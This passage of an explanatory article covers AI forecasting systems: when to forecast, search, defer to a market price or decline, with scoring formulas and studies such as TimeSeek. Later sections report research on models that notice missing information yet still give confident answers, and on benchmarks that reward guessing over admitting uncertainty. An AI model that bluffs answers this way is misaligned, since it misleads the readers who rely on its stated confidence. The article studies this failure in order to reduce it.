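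There are good reasons to doubt that it explains much of the difference. FutureSearch structured its agent's rationales with separate sections for the strongest arguments on each side, so the agent had to write about how it could be wrong. The general agents had no such structure. The grader was a single language model that saw only the final rationales, and an agent may consider its blind spots without writing about them there.

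The ranking method also exaggerates the contrast. Only three elements of each rationale can rank in the top three, so one can rise just because another falls. The search for information was usually in the top three for the general agents but much less often for FutureSearch's agent, which left room for pre-mortems. FutureSearch's human forecasters considered the comparison on searching unrealistic.

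FutureSearch's agent had other advantages. The team averaged several runs, recalibrated forecasts against past results and supplied forecasts on related questions, and they acknowledge that the agent may be overfitted to BTF-2. Averaging four forecasts from the general agents (apparently two runs of Claude and one each of Gemini and GPT-5.4) gave a Brier score of 0.125, which closes nearly half the gap between Claude's 0.130 and the FutureSearch agent's 0.119. An experiment that added a pre-mortem to one agent and changed nothing else would be much better evidence of the pre-mortem's effect, although Liptay and colleagues caution that an agent told to consider something may not do so.

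Repeated runs of the same agent can agree even when they all lack information they need, so running it several times doesn't replace checking what is missing. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 questions chosen because earlier forecasts had done badly on them. On 89 of these, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of those outcomes must have been genuine surprises, but on others the runs may all have lacked the same information.

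One of the paper's case studies illustrates such a gap with a question about whether Brazil's lower house would approve a circular economy bill by the end of 2025. Claude gave 30% because the house had scheduled the bill many times without voting on it. Most of Claude's 17 searches were about bill numbers and procedure, and none mentioned the climate. Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. FutureSearch's agent took this into account and gave 70%. The house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, Claude came across the summit but raised its forecast only to 35%.

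## Deciding whether to forecast, search, defer or decline

Broader searches might have improved Claude's forecast on the Brazilian bill, but research costs money and doesn't always help. On some questions, a market price or a base rate will be more accurate than the model's forecast, whatever the model finds. For each question, a forecasting system can therefore forecast with the information it has, search first, defer to a fallback such as a market price, or decline to give a probability.

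### The rule for factual questions

The decision is simplest when an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose someone asks a model when the mining company in Peru opened its first pit, and the model's best guess has a probability $s$ of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points, and "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score for answering is:

$$s - (1-s)k$$

This is above zero when $s > k/(1+k)$. To make it worth answering only above some threshold $t$, the penalty has to be:

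$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, so the model should answer. At 70% the average is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ points, so it should decline. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and even a wild guess scores better on average than declining.

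Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggested in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests of language models should state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. They mistakenly give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which actually produces a threshold of 67%. Developers can also train models to follow such thresholds, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

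Chow derived this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, using losses instead of points. An error has a loss of 1, declining has a loss of $c$, and a right answer has no loss. Answering then has an expected loss of $1-s$, so the system should answer when $s > 1-c$. A loss of 0.25 for declining gives the same 75% threshold.

Chow's rule assumes that $s$ is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and declined questions when the estimated probabilities are wrong. Language models' stated confidence can be wrong enough to reverse the decision. When the small Eternis forecaster stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. With a penalty of 3, it would lose an average of 0.2 points per answer at that confidence, although 93% is far above the threshold. Its developers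 would have to correct its confidence against past results before using any threshold.

Chow's rule suits forecasts with short answers, like the Eternis ones. It suits yes-or-no forecasts much less well, because their answers are themselves probabilities.

### Why the rule fails for probabilities

One way to copy the rule is to treat each forecast as a prediction of "yes" or "no". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where declining carries a penalty of 0.2. The system predicts "yes" above 80%, predicts "no" below 20%, and otherwise declines. A reader who wants to know whether the second pit is closer to 30% or 60% likely would learn nothing from this system, because it declines in both cases.

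A more natural version uses the expected Brier score, which is $p(1-p)$ for a calibrated forecast $p$. There is a corresponding rule for models that predict quantities. In *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023), a system can hand a case to a person at a fixed cost $c$, and the best policy is to do so when the variance of the outcome is greater than $c$. For a yes-or-no event, the variance is $p(1-p)$. With a cost of 0.20, the system declines when:

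$$p(1-p) > 0.20 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 0.28 < p < 0.72 \ \text{(approximately)}$$

This rule removes every question with a very uncertain outcome, including those on which the model may have better information than anyone else. Suppose traders give the second pit a 50% chance because few of them have looked into it, while the model has read the permits and forecasts 70%. The model's forecast has an expected score of 0.21, so the rule discards it. Yet the rule would keep a forecast of 3% on an event that everyone already gives a 3% chance.

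The rule also accepts confident mistakes. If a model with no data on the mine gives a probability of 85%, the estimated score is $0.85 \times 0.15 \approx 0.13$, and the rule accepts the forecast. But if such projects open on time 30% of the time, the real expected score is 0.51. A model could also get more of its forecasts accepted by giving more extreme probabilities, since changing 70% to 80% lowers $p(1-p)$ from 0.21 to 0.16 without any new information.

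The main error is assuming a fixed penalty for abstaining. If a person or a market takes over a hard question, they will probably get a worse Brier score on it too, because some outcomes, such as a coin toss, are unpredictable for everyone. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the penalty to differ between questions, which comes closer to what a forecaster needs. For a forecast, the natural penalty is the expected score of whatever the reader will use instead.

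### Comparing the forecast with a fallback

Let $m$ be the fallback's probability and $q$ the true probability, meaning how often events like this one happen given everything that anyone could find out in time. As with a badly chosen base rate, each forecast's expected Brier score is $q(1-q)$ plus its squared distance from $q$. The first part is the same for both, so it cancels. The expected gain from using the model is:

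$$\text{Gain} = (m-q)^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The system should forecast when the gain is positive, that is, when $p$ is closer to $q$ than $m$ is. Suppose the market gives the second pit 50%, the model gives 70%, and the true probability is 65%. The gain is $0.15^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.0225 - 0.0025 = 0.02$. The model's expected score is 0.23 and the market's is 0.25, so the model does better even though both scores look poor.

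The two rules disagree in most of the cases discussed so far:

| Case | $m$ | $p$ | $q$ | $p(1-p)$ | Cut-off at 0.20 | Gain over the fallback | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pit, model has read the permits | 50% | 70% | 65% | 0.21 | Decline | +0.020 | Forecast |
| Second pit, model has no data | 30% | 85% | 30% | 0.13 | Forecast | −0.303 | Defer |
| Long shot that the market prices correctly | 3% | 10% | 3% | 0.09 | Forecast | −0.005 | Defer |
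| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | Decline | 0 | Either |

Nobody can observe $q$, but settled questions make it possible to estimate the average gain without it. If $y$ is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, the difference between the two Brier scores on a single question is:

$$(m-y)^2 - (p-y)^2$$

Averaged over many questions, this difference approaches the average gain. In the permit example, the difference is $+0.16$ if the pit opens and $-0.24$ if it doesn't. With a true probability of 65%, the average is $0.65 \times 0.16 - 0.35 \times 0.24 = 0.02$, the same as before.

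A single outcome is very weak evidence. The difference in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.19, nearly ten times the gain. Developers would need about 360 independent questions of this kind for a gain of 0.02 to be two standard errors above zero. They will not have 360 settled questions about Peruvian mines, so they have to group questions by features observable in advance, such as topic, time left, market price and number of traders.

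### Where models have beaten the crowd

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this kind of selection. Its system used GPT-4 to search for news and averaged six forecasts. On 914 test questions from five platforms, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd.

They then looked for conditions under which the system did relatively well, using a separate set of older questions. It did best when the crowd was between 30% and 70%, when the question had opened fairly recently, and when the search had found at least five relevant articles. They applied these conditions to the test questions:

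| Condition | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| At least five articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

(The average in the first row gives the crowd four times as much weight as the system. The others weight them equally.)

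Under all three conditions, the system's Brier score got much worse, but the system went from losing to the crowd to slightly beating it. A cut-off on $p(1-p)$ would have removed many of these questions. Having more articles instead improved the system's score but left it slightly further behind the crowd, perhaps because the crowd had read the same news.

The lead of 0.007 is small and uncertain. Halawi and colleagues report that it is more than 1.5 standard errors, but they say those errors are probably too low because the system forecast each question on several dates. The system's advantage also shrank on new questions. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system led by 0.047 on the older questions (0.199 against the crowd's 0.246) and by 0.002 on the test questions. An advantage found by picking a model's best conditions from past results is likely to shrink in the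 same way.

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, looked for similar patterns with newer models. They chose 150 yes-or-no markets on Kalshi, with 30 each in politics, sport, economics, science and technology, and finance. Ten models forecast every market at five points in its life, once with web search and once without, which makes 15,000 forecasts. The models did not see the market price. The skill scores below use that price as the baseline, so a positive score means that the model beat the market. All are for models with search:

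| Share of the market's life that had passed | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models that beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.118 | +0.085 | 4 of 10 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.022 | −0.095 | 1 of 10 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.311 | −0.344 | None |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.579 | −0.595 | None |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.942 | −0.960 | None |

Shortly after a prediction market opens, few people have traded and the price may not yet reflect public information. By the time it closes, traders have followed the news for weeks, and a model that runs a few searches can add little.

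The results also depended on how certain the market was:

| Market price | Forecasts per model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Models that beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 129 | +0.301 | 7 of 10 |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 100 | +0.074 | 2 of 10 |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 267 | −0.188 | None |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | −0.692 | None |

When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 percentage points, it won 81% of the time on markets priced between 40% and 60%, but only 20% of the time on near-certain ones. A large disagreement with a near-certain market is therefore usually a sign that the model has missed something.

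Skill scores make Claude's losses on near-certain markets look larger than they are. The market's Brier score on these questions is so small that a slightly worse score gives a very negative skill score. If the market scored about 0.05 on near-certain questions and 0.25 on toss-ups, Claude's score was about 0.03 worse per forecast on near-certain questions and about 0.075 better on toss-ups. Using Claude on toss-ups and the market price everywhere else would have improved on the market by about 0.013 per forecast overall, while using Claude on everything was 7% worse than the market.

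That estimate is optimistic because the policy was chosen after the results were known. The study's 15,000 forecasts also provide less evidence than 15,000 independent forecasts would. Each model forecast the same 150 markets at every date, so one surprising outcome can count five times, and the 129 toss-up forecasts may come from far fewer markets. Lee and colleagues report no confidence intervals and call their comparisons descriptive.

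Leaks could also have affected the results, since the searches relied on a date filter. Leaked information would help the models, so it might explain some of their early wins but not their losses near closing. It can't explain all the early wins, because GPT-5.2 beat the market near opening without any search, with a skill score of +0.125.

The models in TimeSeek are about a year old, and newer ones may stay competitive for longer. In the tests on questions from July 2026, for example, the leading agents matched Polymarket when they could search. But the same broad pattern appeared with GPT-4 in 2024 and with models from late 2025, so it is a reasonable starting assumption for a new system. Finding the exact boundary requires fresh data for each model.

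### Combining forecasts instead of choosing one

A system that already has a market price doesn't have to choose between it and the model. It can start from the market and move part of the way towards the model:

$$h = m + \lambda(p-m)$$

A weight $\lambda$ of 0 means deferring completely, and 1 means using the model alone. Suppose the market gives the second pit 50%, the true probability is 65%, and an overconfident model gives 90%. Replacing the market's forecast with the model's would give a gain of $0.0225 - 0.0625 = -0.04$, which is a loss. But moving 37.5% of the way towards the model ($\lambda = 0.375$) gives 65%, for a gain of 0.0225. The partial move helps because the model is right that the probability is above 50%, even though its forecast is further from the truth than the market's.

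Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, call the gain from replacing the existing forecast its "replacement advantage" and the gain from the best mixture its "combination value". The best weight over a group of questions is:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(p-m)(y-m)]}{\mathbb{E}[(p-m)^2]}$$

The numerator is positive if the outcome tends to fall on the same side of the market's forecast as the model's forecast. If the model's disagreements with the market are unrelated to the market's errors, the weight is zero and the system should defer to the market, however confident the model is.

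They tested this on 4,974 settled questions with four open models from the Llama and gpt-oss families. The models had no search tool and did not see the existing forecast, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the existing forecasts (0.0757 after recalibration). Yet mixing all four models with the existing forecasts lowered the score to 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

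For each forecast, the system learned its weights only from questions that had already settled. It fitted one set of weights to all these questions and another to each source, such as Polymarket, then blended the two. With $n$ settled questions from a source, the source's own weights made up $n/(n+50)$ of the blend, which would be 17% for ten questions and 80% for 200. Until 150 questions had settled in total, the system returned the existing forecast.

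The language models added most on questions that few people had forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants relative to others from the same source, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. On 520 questions about economic data, conflicts and other measured series, the mixture scored 0.169 and the statistical models alone scored 0.174, so language models could also improve a statistical fallback.

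These gains may not hold up. On 1,173 later, held-out questions, the improvement was 0.0023, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero. The models were also small, and they produced all their forecasts after the events, so they could have learned some outcomes despite the researchers' checks on training cutoffs. A stronger model with search might add more, though it might also find the same news that market prices already reflect.

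The study also found that a model's stated confidence did not predict when its forecast would beat the existing one, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Asking the model for the probability that its forecast would have the lower error worked a little better, at 0.59, and a predictor fitted to past results did best, at 0.68. A model's confidence can therefore be a fairly good guide to whether its forecast is right but almost no guide to whether it is better than the market's, probably because questions that are easy for the model are usually easy for everyone.

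If the developer plans to combine the model's forecast with an existing one, it's better to hide the existing forecast from the model at first. When Tiwari and colleagues showed it to the models, the models' own scores improved, but the combination value fell by 53%, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models' forecasts had moved closer to the existing one, so they had less to add. Combining can still help when the model sees the existing forecast. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) had models treat the market price as a baseline to evaluate, on markets about which words executives would say on earnings calls. Mixing the resulting forecasts with the price still improved predictions.

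### When searching is worth it

A model should search when it lacks the answer to a factual question. A forecaster always lacks the answer to an open question, so its decision to search should depend on whether searching would change its forecast enough to be worthwhile.

If a forecaster is calibrated both before and after searching, there is a simple way to measure this. Let $p$ be the forecast before the search and $p'$ the forecast after it. The expected improvement in the Brier score is:

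$$\mathbb{E}[(p'-p)^2]$$

For the mayoral election between Torres and Vega, this is the 0.16 the model could gain by reading the local press. A search that typically moves a forecast from 30% to either 25% or 35% improves the score by only 0.0025. A developer could search thoroughly on a sample of questions, measure how far the forecasts move in each topic, and stop searching in topics where they barely move.

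The formula fails if the news misleads the model. In Karkar and Chopra's tariff example, the forecast rose from 12% to 42%. The formula gives this as an improvement of 0.09, but the Brier score got worse, from 0.014 to 0.176. Comparing the actual scores with and without search is safer once enough questions have settled.

TimeSeek compares models' forecasts with and without search. Search improved every model's overall skill score, by 0.14 to 0.59, but lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. The topic mattered more than the date. Search helped all ten models on economics and sport, but hurt seven of them on politics and six on science and technology. On politics, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search (−0.005) but did far worse with search (−0.484). Each topic had only 30 markets, so a few surprising outcomes could have caused much of the variation between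 topics.

Claude's forecasts were not always better when it searched more. Its skill score was −0.811 with one to three searches, +0.109 with four to seven, and −0.115 with 13 or more. Claude chose how many searches to run and may have searched more on harder questions, so these scores don't show that seven is a good limit. Running the same questions with different search limits would be a better test.

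Research on factual questions shows another risk, which is that searching makes models less willing to decline. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without search. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share on which models correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper's headline figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are relative changes.)

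Much of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points. As in AbstentionBench, the unanswerable questions include some about future events, and only abstaining on them counts as correct, so the results don't show that search harms forecasts.

Xie and colleagues' explanation, that web pages mostly record what people know and seldom mention what nobody knows, is still relevant to forecasting. On unanswerable questions, models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the retrieved pages suggested there was no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all the pages seemed to support one. A search for the second pit could easily return articles about other mines and old company announcements, but it's unlikely to return a page saying that no one has reported on the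 project this year. The system has to detect that absence itself, for example by checking whether any page is both recent and about the right mine.

Simple instructions helped six of the models abstain more often. Telling them that they could abstain raised their average abstention rate from 50% to 60%, and having them first judge whether the question was answerable raised it to about 62%. Both instructions lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 1.5 points. GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain after a run of answerable questions in the same conversation, so a system that forecasts many questions should probably start a new conversation for each.

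A model could also use its self-assessment to decide whether to search at all. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, asked models whether they needed outside information, then applied a probe to the activations behind the first word, "yes" or "no". They set separate thresholds for the two words, because a high score suggested that a "yes" was correct but that a "no" was wrong. These are the shares of correct decisions about whether to search:

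| Model | Model's own "yes" or "no" | Threshold on the probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 75% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | 84% | 86% |

The probe beat a threshold on the token probability by only one or two points, and with at most 300 questions, chance could explain that difference. The test was also fairly easy, since half the questions were about well-known facts, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun, and half were about recent news. A forecaster faces a harder choice, because nearly every question about an open event depends partly on recent news.

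Developers can also train models to search less. *SMART* (2025) uses over 3,000 questions with worked reasoning that shows which steps a model can do from memory and which need a tool. *Act Wisely* (2026) penalises unnecessary tool calls during training. Neither approach targets forecasting, where it could make forecasts less accurate if the model learned to rely on outdated knowledge. For example, if the model recalls that construction of the second pit was on schedule two years ago, it may not check for later delays.

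### What declining means for the reader

A reader who gets no forecast still has to rely on some probability, usually their own guess. Declining therefore defers to the reader, and the gain formula applies with the reader's guess as $m$. Suppose a reader would guess that the second pit has a 50% chance of opening on time, while 30% of such projects do. Giving the base rate improves the expected score by $(0.50-0.30)^2 = 0.04$, so the system should give it, labelled as a base rate, unless the reader knows more about the mine than the system does.

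Declining is therefore the right choice less often for forecasts than for factual questions. It makes sense when no base rate clearly applies or when the reader is better informed than the model, and perhaps when the reader is likely to mistake a rough base rate for the result of research and act on it.

### A decision procedure

Lee and colleagues suggest training a system to choose whether to forecast, search or defer, but leave that to future work. The procedure below also includes declining. It is based on the findings above, but nobody has tested its steps together.

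1. Check that the question is well defined and that its assumptions are true. If not, point out the problem and decline.

2. Find a fallback and hide it from the model. Use the price in an active market if there is one, then a statistical model, then a base rate. Record how many people have traded or forecast, because a price set by three traders deserves much less trust than one set by thousands.

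3. Make a quick forecast and decide whether to search. Search if it has improved scores on similar settled questions by enough to cover its cost. If there is no such record, search when the answer could depend on events after the model's cutoff. Stop when further results no longer change the forecast, and check that at least one result is recent and about the right subject.

4. Estimate the gain over the fallback from settled questions of the same kind. If it is clearly positive, forecast. If the fallback is also informative, combine the two with a weight fitted to past results. The best candidates are new markets, markets with few traders and prices near 50%.

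5. Defer if the estimated gain is zero or negative, or if too few questions have settled to estimate it. Give the fallback's number and say where it came from. When the market is nearly certain and the model strongly disagrees, defer unless the model can point to specific evidence that traders are likely to have missed.

6. Decline if there is no usable fallback and the search has found nothing relevant. Say what is missing, such as the company's latest filing, so that the reader knows what would make a forecast possible.

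## Why a model that notices missing information still answers

A decision procedure only helps if the model follows it. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that essential information is missing and then answer anyway, like the model that had no data on the second pit but still gave 85%. One explanation is that developers score models in ways that reward guessing. Other explanations come from studying the components inside a model that push it towards answering or declining.

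### How often models notice and answer anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately whether models notice that a question lacks necessary information and whether they decline to answer it. In a typical question, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark and eats two slices. The model has to work out how many slices are left, but the question doesn't say how many there were to begin with.

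A language model judged from each response's reasoning whether the tested model had detected the missing information, and from the final answer whether it had abstained. Human labels agreed with the judge on about 96% of 300 responses for each task. However, the judge's instructions for detection stated that the question had missing information, so the judge may have counted some passing doubts as detection.

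The models that Gu and colleagues call frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of these questions. The lowest figure matches that of a small open model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, so the range is a poor guide to the leading models of 2026. Gu and colleagues studied that model and Qwen3-30B in more detail. The table, calculated from their published rates, assumes that a model noticed the missing information whenever it abstained, which was true of all 200 abstentions that people checked.

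| Model | Did not notice the gap | Noticed but answered | Noticed and abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek 14B, instructed to check first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek 14B, after reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, instructed to check first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
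| Qwen3-30B, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |

The original models answered about 60% of the questions on which they had noticed that information was missing. But more often they failed to notice, so abstaining every time they did notice would have raised abstention only to 45% for DeepSeek and 53% for Qwen.

The reinforcement learning was "plain" because it rewarded only the outcome. The reward was 1 for abstaining when information was missing or for solving a complete problem, -1 for abstaining on a complete problem, and 0 for any other answer. Abstention roughly tripled, while accuracy on complete problems fell by less than two percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the models acting on what they noticed. DeepSeek's abstention rate would have risen from 19% to 27% if it had only become better at noticing missing information, and to 37% if it had only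 become better at acting on what it noticed.

Some of the remaining gap may be a sensible response to this reward. Let $u$ be the model's probability that something is missing, and $c$ its chance of solving the problem if nothing is. Abstaining earns $u-(1-u)$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)c$, so the model should abstain only when:

$$u > \frac{1+c}{2+c}$$

With $c = 0.9$, the threshold is about 66%. A model that is only 55% sure information is missing should therefore answer, but the judge might still count its suspicion as detection.

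(The size of Qwen's remaining gap is uncertain. The table uses a detection rate of 69.4% after training, but elsewhere Gu and colleagues give 77.8%, which would mean that Qwen noticed the gap but answered 14% of the time, not 6%.)

Instructing the original models to verify, before reasoning, that they had all the necessary information raised abstention about as much as the training did. The models could therefore already decline to answer when they noticed that information was missing, but they usually didn't do so unprompted.

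### The incentive to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argued that tests reward models for guessing, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed this explanation further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

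Most influential tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that only WildBench gives any. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with factual errors. Developers use such tests to choose training data, methods and models, so they may end up selecting models that guess.

OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates the problem with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a newer small model. Kalai and colleagues later ran their own comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, first with the questions alone and then with a statement that only right answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure:

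| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2026 run, questions alone | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026 run, questions alone | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026 run, guessing encouraged | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| 2026 run, guessing encouraged | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

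Measured by accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini in both ordinary comparisons, although it gives about three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher when the instructions encourage guessing.

The last comparison also shows that GPT-5-mini had been declining questions it was likely to get wrong. Given only the questions, it was right on 43% of those it answered. A short instruction encouraging it to guess was enough to make it answer about 62 more questions per 100, but it got only about six more right, a success rate of roughly 9% on the additional questions.

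This shows that scoring instructions can change a model's behaviour, but not that benchmarks made o4-mini guess. The two models differ in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Their argument is consistent with the fall in abstention after reasoning training in AbstentionBench and with the effect of Gu and colleagues' reward for abstaining.

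Stating a penalty for errors doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models nearly always abstained more when the credit was higher. But under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for each error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They may have been overconfident, or a trained habit of answering may have outweighed the instruction.

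Guessing probably starts before benchmarks play any part. Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage of training, predicting the next word, creates pressure to make up facts even if the training text has no errors. In a simplified setting, they find that:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \gtrsim \text{share of training facts that appear exactly once}$$

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. A small mine in Peru may well have appeared only once, in a local news report. Later training is supposed to remove such errors, and the incentive argument is meant to explain why some remain.

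### Whether forecasters have the same incentive

Kalai and colleagues did not test forecasts, and the usual way of scoring forecasts changes the incentive. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 30% chance that the second pit will open by June. Its expected scores are:

| Response | Right-or-wrong score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, counted as "no" | 0.70 | 0.21 |
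| 0%, counted as "no" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 85%, counted as "yes" | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Declines | 0 | 0.25 if the organiser counts it as 50% |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model that estimates a 70% chance can report 100% without penalty, because the score depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. The Brier score penalises that exaggeration by 0.09 on average. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The incentive to overstate confidence should therefore be much weaker.

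The Brier score gives no credit for declining, though. If the organiser counts a missing forecast as 50%, a calibrated forecast scores at least as well on average as declining. "30%, but I found nothing about this mine" also scores the same as "30%". Training on the Brier score should therefore teach a model to give moderate probabilities when it lacks information, but not to tell the reader that it lacks information.

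Other incentives may also encourage bluffing. A contest that rewards only the winner can favour extreme forecasts, since a bold forecaster will occasionally get lucky and beat a large field of honest ones. A general model may also have picked up a habit of guessing in maths or coding tasks, where answers are rewarded as simply right or wrong. Forecasting models sometimes notice a problem and ignore it. In Karkar and Chopra's study, a model wrote that "MATS" was ambiguous and then based its forecast on the trucking show, but a single example doesn't show how common this is or whether scoring caused it.

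### Familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) offers a different kind of explanation by tracing the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model declines to answer by default, a result Anthropic called counter-intuitive. A group of components, or circuit, favours declining, and other components that respond to familiar names switch it off. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers because "Michael Jordan" is a familiar name.

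The switch can go wrong, as IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also notes. The model may recognise the name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, but lack the fact the user wants. Recognising the name can still turn off the default refusal, and the model then makes up an answer. This is a failure of monitoring as much as of control, because the circuit responds to whether the name is familiar, not whether the model has the fact.

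It's unclear whether all models decline by default when asked about unfamiliar names. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73% of Jung and Gonen's questions about invented concepts, which such a default should mostly prevent. Names built from familiar parts, like "entermolecule chemistry", may be enough to switch off the default, or some models may have a much weaker one.

Lindsey and colleagues' finding concerns facts about people and things. A forecasting question may contain a very familiar name even though nobody knows the outcome. If the same mechanism affects forecasts, a model with no relevant news should be more likely to give a confident forecast about Apple than about the Peruvian company.

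### A circuit for answering or declining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) looks for the components behind the decision to answer or abstain in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It uses 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. In one dataset, the unanswerable questions have no known answer, and some are about future events. In the other two, they come with a text that lacks the necessary information.

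Before a model starts its reply, it gives every possible first token a score $z_t$. Nguyen and colleagues made a set $\mathcal{A}$ of 17 tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and put all the others in a set $\mathcal{C}$. They then calculated:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

The sign of $\Delta$ indicates whether the model is about to answer question $x$ (positive) or decline (negative), and it matched the model's full reply 97.6% of the time. $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

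Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a failure of control, since the models contain information about which questions are unanswerable but answer some of them anyway. However, the models in their study also declined about 29% of the answerable questions, which suggests that the models have only an imperfect signal of which questions are answerable. Such a signal would produce both kinds of error, whereas a simple bias towards answering can't explain so many mistaken refusals.

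To find the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of the most promising components and trained the gates to make $\Delta$ higher on answerable questions and lower on unanswerable ones. They did this in two runs, one with added pressure to open all the gates and one with added pressure to close them. The components whose gates resisted this pressure form the circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Components labelled "commitment-promoting" tend to act earlier than "abstention-promoting" ones. The researchers conclude that a push towards answering builds up first, and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

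They tested this by removing each group:

| Components removed | Replies that changed from declining to answering | Replies that changed from answering to declining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |

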